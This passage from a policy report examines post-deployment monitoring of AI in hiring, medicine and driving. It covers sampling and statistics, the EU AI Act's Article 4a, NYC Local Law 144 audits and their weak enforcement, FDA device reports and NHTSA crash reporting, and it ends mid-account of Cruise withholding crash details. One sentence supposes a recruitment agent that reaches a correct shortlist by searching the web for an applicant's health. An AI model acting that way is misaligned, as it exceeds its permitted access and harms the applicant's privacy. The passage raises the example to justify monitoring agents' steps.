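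Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, so a hiring tool that wrongly puts parents returning to work at the bottom of its list can still have an excellent record among the people hired.

The remedy is to examine a random sample of the cases that the system screened out. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for AI that reports X-rays without a doctor. Radiologists would re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. An employer can have recruiters read random low-ranked applications, as in the specimen monitoring plan. But recruiters' opinions are only a proxy for job performance and may share the tool's bias. Interviewing and hiring a few low-ranked applicants at random would give better evidence, but few employers will accept the expense voluntarily.

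Careful sampling reduces the number of cases people need to read. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 rejected applications were borderline and the rest were clear rejections. Recruiters read 200 from each group and find 20 wrong rejections among the borderline cases and one among the others. Weighted by group size, the estimated share of wrong rejections is (1,000 × 10% + 9,000 × 0.5%) ÷ 10,000 = 1.45%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) combines such grouping with a higher chance of selection for suspicious cases. Under mild conditions, this gives more precise estimates than either technique alone for the same number of checked cases.

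### Missing data on ethnicity and Article 4a

An employer cannot calculate an impact ratio for ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them. Many European employers do not ask, partly because data protection law restricts the use of such data. Large US employers have long had to report the make-up of their workforce, but the EEOC (2026) has proposed abolishing the reports. The reports cover employees, not applicants, but without them some employers may stop recording ethnicity.

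Article 4a of the AI Act removes part of the legal obstacle to checking AI systems for bias in the EU. It permits the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age, to detect and correct bias. Previously, Article 10(5) gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so a provider can start checking its hiring tool before December 2027.

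Besides strict necessity, six conditions apply:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
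- its records explain why it needed the data.

A provider could test its tool with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. It may have to explain why this is not enough, and it can answer that the test shows how the tool reacts to names but not what happened to the people who applied.

The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with good statistics. Reliable statistics on a group that makes up a tenth of applicants may require data on 3,000 applicants, and few employers have that many for one occupation. Employers can share totals, but nobody can link their individual records to look for causes. Read literally, the ban would even stop an independent auditor from seeing the individual data. A court might read "other parties" more narrowly, since the ban is meant to prevent misuse.

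Deletion also limits later checks. If a new complaint concerns older applicants from one ethnic group, an employer that kept only totals by ethnicity cannot break those totals down by age.

The permission also does not require applicants to state their ethnicity. If half of each group declines, the comparison requires 6,000 applicants instead of 3,000. If those who expect discrimination are more likely to decline, the result will be biased however many people apply.

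Article 4a also does not require deployers to look for bias. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for it, but that duty concerns the data they use to train and test the systems.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

When each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A provider that tests four metrics each month runs 48 tests a year. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%.

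The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-alarm risk of about 0.1%, and detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 cases instead of 790. The provider with 40 hospitals still needs less than a month to collect them, but the single hospital now needs three years. Dolin and colleagues recommend newer methods that limit the proportion of false alarms across many continuing tests, which usually loses less power than the simple correction.

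A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits data that arrive one case at a time. It keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. If the chart is set to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, each error adds 0.69 to the score and each correct output subtracts 0.01, but the score never falls below zero. One error therefore outweighs 68 correct outputs, and a cluster of errors soon pushes the score over the limit that triggers an alarm.

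Luis and colleagues used charts of this type to see whether the odds of an AI tool reporting a given finding had doubled or halved, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They set each limit by simulating 5,000 runs in which nothing changed, so that a chart would give a false alarm about 5% of the time over the whole study. This accounts for checking one chart repeatedly. But a tool that reports many findings needs many charts, each with its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm is higher.

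A false alarm may give the provider reason to consider that its system breaches the Act, and a warning to customers may lead them to suspend use of the system. A provider can reduce the number of alarms by testing less often or comparing fewer groups, so a monitoring plan should fix the number of tests and the acceptable rate of false alarms before the results come in.

### When acting on a warning changes the result

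Successful treatment can make a sepsis model look far less accurate than it is. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 15 cases. The records then show five cases of sepsis among the 100 flagged patients, so the model appears to be right 5% of the time instead of 20%.

If the provider retrains the model on these records, the new version may underestimate the risk for future patients who do not receive the treatment, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains. Monitoring could make this more likely, because the apparent rise in false alarms would prompt a conscientious provider to retrain.

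A prediction can also make itself come true. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a test for outcomes that depend on the prediction, and discusses the choice between palliative and curative care. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore stop trying to cure her, her death will make the prediction look correct in the records.

A provider needs some cases in which the output had no influence. More records from ordinary use will not help, because they all reflect what people did with the output. A hospital can run a model silently before switching it on, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Once the model is live, withholding warnings from randomly chosen patients would be hard to defend if the warnings work. A similar test would be easier to defend in hiring, where an employer could hide the ranking from recruiters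 for one vacancy in twenty and compare their choices with those made for the other vacancies.

### Systems built on general-purpose models

The calculations so far only work if someone can judge an output right or wrong. A system built on a language model may summarise a conversation, draft a letter and suggest a next step, and each of these can be partly right. Dolin and colleagues leave such systems out of their proposal because, they argue, monitoring even simpler predictive models is still an unsolved problem.

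One substitute is a marking scheme for each task. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) used this method in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* to evaluate Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to medical consultations and updates the patient's record. Staff of the vendor, Canvas Medical, led the study. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 marking schemes for 823 cases, and the team scored seven versions of the agent against them.

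The first four versions, which used different prompts and data formats, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had a median of 95%. The suppliers' updates apparently mattered more than the vendor's own changes. A provider that depends on another company's model has to expect that an update could also lower scores. A quarter of the fifth version's notes still scored 81% or less, which the median alone would not show.

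The clinicians spent 919 hours on this work, including training, and found treatment plans especially hard to turn into marking criteria. Their cases also stay the same from one version to the next, so the versions can be compared, but nobody can tell from the scores that a clinic has started to see different patients.

For live use, the team had 107 comments from clinicians over about three months. Error reports fell from 79% of the comments in September to 30% in December. The fall is encouraging, but these percentages aren't error rates, because nobody counted the faulty notes that drew no comment. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* likewise says that complaints and serious events are not enough on their own for generative AI in health.

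A language model can write the marking schemes for about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Providers can also have a model do the marking. But if the marking model changes, the provider can no longer tell whether a shift in scores comes from its system or from the marking. Models may also favour text that resembles their own, as they do with CVs. A provider should therefore keep the marking model fixed and have people re-mark a random sample.

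Rao and colleagues point out that an agent may produce different results when given the same task twice, so a provider has to repeat each test several times to learn how often the agent fails. Naveed and colleagues note that an agent can also reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. For example, a recruitment agent might shortlist a suitable applicant after searching the web for information about her health. To catch this, the provider has to record and check the agent's intermediate steps as well as the result.

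Some older measures still work. Whatever model a recruitment agent uses, it either shortlists an applicant or does not, so the employer can compare selection rates between groups. But to assess the tone of its rejection letters or the questions it asks in a screening chat, somebody has to read a sample of them.

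## What happened when New York City required a yearly audit of hiring tools?

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly comparison of selection rates for their hiring tools, which is one of the easier checks on such tools. Few employers have published a result. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. The city agency in charge mostly waited for complaints and received hardly any.

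### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study of how employers responded, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if

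- an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year;
- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website;
- the employer has told candidates that it uses the tool.

The law covers jobs that people do at least partly from an office in the city, and remote jobs in which they report mainly to one (JD Supra, 2023). Candidates may ask for a different procedure, but employers don't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the candidate has a disability.

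The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. New York City (2025) lists the lack of a minimum among the law's limitations.

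Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law's text doesn't specify whether a violation is a tool, a job posting or an applicant. For a supermarket chain that screens 1,000 applicants a day with an unaudited tool, the maximum could be $1,500 or $1.5 million a day. Wright and colleagues assume one violation a day, which gives a maximum of $547,500 a year.

### Which tools count, and who decides

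*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes in full the law's definition of a hiring tool. The definition covers any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed this phrase in its April 2023 rules. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

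Suppose a supermarket chain and a private hospital in New York buy the same hiring tool. The chain's recruiters invite whoever ranks highest, so the chain must have the tool audited. The hospital tells its recruiters to give the ranking no more weight than qualifications, so it doesn't need an audit. Someone who applies to both has the protection of an audit only at the chain.

The employer makes this judgment, and the law contains no formal way to challenge it, so an employer that gets it wrong has little reason to expect a correction. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes a critic who says that many employers avoid the law by pointing to some human involvement. Under DCWP's rules, human involvement alone does not exempt an employer, since a person can make the final choice and still give the score more weight than anything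 else.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

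The researchers found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. Most employers on the list were ones that hire Cornell graduates, but the researchers had added some already known to have posted audits, so the rate among employers in general may well be lower. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices sent only to applicants.

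Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. Someone looking at its website could not tell it apart from a company that is ignoring the law.

Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot conclude that the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, only some of which would involve a breach.

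| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it judged wrongly |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results to itself | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
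| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where hardly anyone can find them | Possibly, since the law requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Telling these cases apart requires knowing which software an employer uses and how its recruiters use it, and researchers cannot demand that information. They can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate the compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

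The audits that employers published are a poor guide to how hiring tools in the city treat applicants. They looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine that starts at $500.

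### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage applications. That software does not always rank or score people, so the gap exaggerates the problem, but probably not by much.

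In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit lists many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex.

The ratios are less reliable than they look because 83% of the audits left out applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 30% and the ratio 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 63% and the ratio 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants,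 and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since it places every unknown applicant in the same group. When they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Most reports (75%) used records of real applicants. An employer may pool its records with those of other employers that use the same tool, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. A further 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. One of these audits assigned random scores to fictitious applicants, so its results gave no information about the tool.

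The law requires an audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 with one from 2024. This does not prove that half of the employers broke the law, because some of the missing audits may not have been due when the search ended in November, and some employers may have stopped using their tools. But several of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's reports. Such an audit meets the yearly deadline but cannot detect drift, because it uses no newer data.

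Even a repeat audit with fresh data is hard to interpret. The reports often omitted the tool's version number, so a reader cannot tell whether a better ratio in 2024 reflects different applicants or a different model. Some employers and auditors also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one. The researchers could compare the two years only because they had saved copies.

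### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so it gains if employers expect stricter enforcement. It produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

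DCWP had reviewed 32 companies whose audits had already been located by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. These violations were not proven, and one company may account for several, but the difference between the two reviews is still large.

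All 32 companies in the review had published something, so they were at least trying to comply. The review would have missed any employer that used a covered tool but published nothing.

DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which was available to advise. It did not routinely check whether companies renewed their audits each year. The Comptroller's staff also pointed to federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints about makers or users of hiring software, which DCWP could have followed up without waiting for anyone in New York to complain. The agency had taken few enforcement actions and had not checked whether companies fixed the problems.

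The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line by calling 311, the city's general information number, and posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The city did not record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so a low number of recorded complaints is weak evidence that applicants had nothing to complain about.

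### Would better drafting or more staff help?

Employers can decide whether the law covers them mainly because it was poorly drafted. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it for, so a recruiter cannot take it out of scope by giving the score a little less weight. New York could adopt a similar test. It could also require every employer that uses ranking software but claims to be exempt to file its reasons with the city, so that failing to file would itself be a breach. Adding inspectors without changing the law would achieve less, because they would have to interview recruiters at each employer to learn how much the score counts.

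Relying on complaints is a deeper problem, because applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that skips the audit is unlikely to send one. The people with the best grounds for complaint are therefore the least likely to know that a tool was used. The working complaint line that the city has now promised will not change this. Inspections that do not depend on complaints would help, but they require staff, and sources disagree on whether they also require a change in the law. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's audit, however, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The agency's reply supports the Comptroller, since it attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources, not a lack of authority.

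The council could also widen the audits, which cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. Research cited by Gerchick and colleagues links this omission to industry lobbying. The measure used for tools that give scores is also weak. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that counting the people above the median can miss bias elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview, but the audit shows no difference. Measuring at the cut-off the employer uses would reveal the disparity.

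The law also leaves the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Better rules could answer some of these questions, but most employers lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's model or training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not a vendor based elsewhere, so a full solution would probably have to come from the state or federal government.

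Better drafting and more staff will not fill all the gaps in the data. Applicants may decline to state their race, and forcing them to answer would create other problems. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of people means little. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the impact ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. Pooling more employers' records would help these groups, but it would hide differences between employers.

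Of the causes, the agency's lack of expertise is the easiest to fix with money. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then head of DCWP, told the city council in June 2025 that her agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also described an "education-first approach" and said the number of complaints was not significant. Resources don't explain everything, though. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations where DCWP found one, and the agency had not used its own workbook.

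Only the council can raise the fines, and it should at least define what a violation is. Under the narrow reading, a large employer could find $1,500 a day tolerable, especially if publishing a low ratio might lead to a lawsuit. But a higher fine would change little while employers that publish nothing can expect not to be questioned about it.

### What the city has changed

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had hardly looked beyond companies that publish audits. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify how to file complaints, train staff, track each complaint to its conclusion, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could show how much weight recruiters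 give a score.

The agency will improve how it handles complaints, but it was unwilling to research why it receives so few. It was also unwilling to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it may review some of them. The main reason for the lack of complaints will therefore remain.

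Around the start of 2026, the agency gained a more combative leader, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the agency's budget and staff, and that a new Research and Analytics Division allows more complex investigations. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine presented an AI strategy in October that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

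The agency has to balance hiring audits with its other work. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division helped recover $131.5 million for food delivery workers and will use its analysts to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour rules. Several other initiatives concern personalised prices, hidden fees and subscriptions. The technology office that DCWP has promised to consult also has unfinished work. Smart Cities Dive reported that a follow-up to a separate 2023 state audit found the office had yet to finish procedures for monitoring the accuracy and bias of the city's own AI.

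The rules and fines of Local Law 144 have attracted less attention. In August 2026, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) still gave $500 as the starting penalty, and DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed 5 July 2023 as the date enforcement would begin. Also in August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) chose three notable developments in the regulation of AI at work, and the one from New York City was the Comptroller's audit, published eight months earlier.

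Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue, but a bill now before the city council, the POWER Act, might eventually reduce the dependence on DCWP. The act, which the NYC Mayor's Office announced in *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (2026), would let New Yorkers sue companies over unfair business practices. Lawyers at Skadden, writing in Law360's *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*, say it would extend to "unlawful practices" but consider its passage uncertain. It is unclear whether a missing bias audit would count as such a practice, and applicants would still have to find out that the employer had used a tool.

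## What do the reporting systems for medical devices and automated cars show?

New York City's agency waited for complaints from applicants who mostly could not know that a tool had ranked them. US regulators of medical devices and cars instead require companies to report problems, and have done so for AI products for years. Crash reports have informed many investigations of driving software. Device reports reveal much less about AI, because a model that is wrong too often for some patients rarely causes a single event that anyone would report. Hiring and credit tools have the same problem, and they also lack most of the conditions that make crash reporting work.

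Policymakers are interested in these systems as models for AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting, the medical term for this practice, "a critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation.

### What companies report about medical devices

A manufacturer must tell the FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The deadline is normally 30 days, but five when the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Importers and facilities such as hospitals have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

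In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched this database for AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%: a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms (319) and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product category does not support the 98% figure, since the four most reported categories add up to 82%.

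The two products are not necessarily worse than the others. Nobody knows how often people use each device, so the reports cannot give a failure rate. A conscientious manufacturer may also report more. Some of the glucose reports describe mistakes by users, such as one who inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. A platform for remotely monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

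Many reports also lack basic facts, and those on AI devices are less complete than the rest.

| Information | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in reports on medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing location matters most for AI, because a model's accuracy can vary from hospital to hospital, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. If reports on such a model came mainly from one hospital, an analyst using the public database could not tell. Manufacturers often cannot get missing information later. For example, the maker of the glucose monitor recorded that one user refused to help with troubleshooting and that another never answered its messages.

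The label on a report can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports concern deaths, and in both cases the family member who called the company did not blame the device. In another case, software for analysing heart scans gave a patient a negative result, which doctors found to be wrong after the patient suffered serious chest pain. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. Such over-reporting is the lesser problem for a regulator, which can read the description and set the report aside.

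### Why a wrong prediction is not a malfunction

About 91% of the reports fall into the category "malfunction", which suits a cracked part or a failed alarm but not a prediction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may have worked correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it overestimates the risk. This fault shows only across many patients, while the FDA's system collects reports on single events.

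The Epic model would have posed the same difficulty. A nurse looking at any one sepsis case it missed would have seen nothing unusual, since every model misses some. The Michigan researchers found the pattern only by comparing thousands of hospital stays.

Errors concentrated in one group are even harder to report. Suppose a skin cancer app misses 5% of melanomas in light-skinned patients and 20% in dark-skinned ones. Each missed cancer might lead to a report, but the standard categories would not link it to the patient's skin colour. Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. Babic and colleagues point out that these doctors would have little reason to report this, so the manufacturer and the FDA might never find out.

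The researchers propose a quarterly report in which manufacturers disclose significant updates to the training data, changes in where hospitals use the device and on which patients, and how well it performs, including for different groups of patients. This would be closer to the monitoring plan for the hiring tool than to an accident report. Manufacturers would file it whether or not a patient had been harmed, but they would need outcome data from hospitals.

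### Recalls without warning

A larger study suggests that the databases often contain no warning before a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices.

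Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, half of those 43 within 458 days of authorisation. Twenty-two of the recalled devices had no report and no safety notice. Either the companies and regulators learned of the faults in another way, or the search, which relied on product and manufacturer names, missed some records.

The existing reports are informative about recalls. Of the 77 devices with at least one report or notice, 21 (27%) had a recall, compared with 2.7% of the devices without any. Part of this link is circular, because a European safety notice often announces the correction itself. But even among devices that appeared only in the American database, six of 36 (17%) had a recall.

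Among recalled devices, Ren and colleagues most often found problems with how people used the device, not with the software itself. They also found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Other differences between the devices explain much of this gap. For an otherwise typical device with no safety reports, their model estimates the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with wide margins of error.

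*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives similar figures for devices cleared up to July 2023, with adverse events reported for 5.2% and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, since many only help a radiologist read an image. It is equally possible that their errors are harder to notice, and these data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

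The FDA can require a study after approval for high-risk devices, and *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) gives heart implants and automated insulin delivery as examples. This power probably affects few AI devices. Of the 903 that Ren and colleagues examined, only six were implants, while 664 were standalone software.

The FDA has begun to look for alternatives. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure performance in use and detect drift. Neither step requires manufacturers to monitor their devices.

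### Crash reports on automated cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving driving software. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) counts 108 recipients of the order, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

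The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A company must report a crash within five days if the software was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and

- somebody died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an airbag deployed; or
- a vehicle needed towing, but only if an automated driving system was involved.

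Companies report many of the less serious crashes of automated driving systems once a month. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Under NHTSA's order, the duty to report a crash starts as soon as a company has notice of it. A newspaper article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified the claim. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a provider can first consider whether its system is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. NHTSA therefore receives some reports of crashes in which the software worked correctly, but companies cannot screen out those crashes before the agency learns of them.

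NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance, and a second followed in April 2023. The third, in force since June 2025, replaced the one-day deadline for the worst crashes with the five-day one and excluded many minor collisions. It also ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes, and scheduled updates when there was nothing new to add. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the third amendment for dropping Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle needed towing, and for failing to address underreporting.

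In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order in this form. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA names 106 reporting companies and expects about 9,600 submissions a year, which should take the companies 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The agency publishes the data every month and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. However, Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA withdrew a separate proposal to offer companies exemptions from vehicle standards in return for more reporting and public disclosure.

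### What the crash data can and cannot do

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. It says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. The agency calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and has refused to make it a way to compare companies. Companies do not report how far their cars drive, so 40 crashes could mean one per 25,000 miles or one per million. NHTSA also warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash, so totals can exceed the number of crashes.

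Some commenters wanted NHTSA to have the reports independently verified. The agency declined because it wants to receive them while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints, and can demand mileage or other details once it has opened an investigation.

Under the order, an incident counts as a crash only if there is a physical impact, and NHTSA has refused to add near misses. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything is therefore not covered, even though the delay can lead to a death. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of the agency told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim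 at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how automated cars behave on the road.

In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles and that together they killed three people and injured 11 others. An inattentive driver could explain one such crash, but five with the same software and the same kind of obstacle justify asking whether the software is at fault. The investigation has not yet answered that question.

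### The Cruise crash

The best-documented breach of the order was by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) owned. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, which had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software misread the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped again.

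At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted on an internal channel that the robotaxi had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators that day. The company's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the other driver.

At 10:30 a.m. Cruise staff showed NHTSA a video over a poor internet connection, paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody mentioned the dragging. An hour later they met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, and again relied on a video that probably did not play properly. Cruise's staff had planned to show the video without describing the events, then answer questions.

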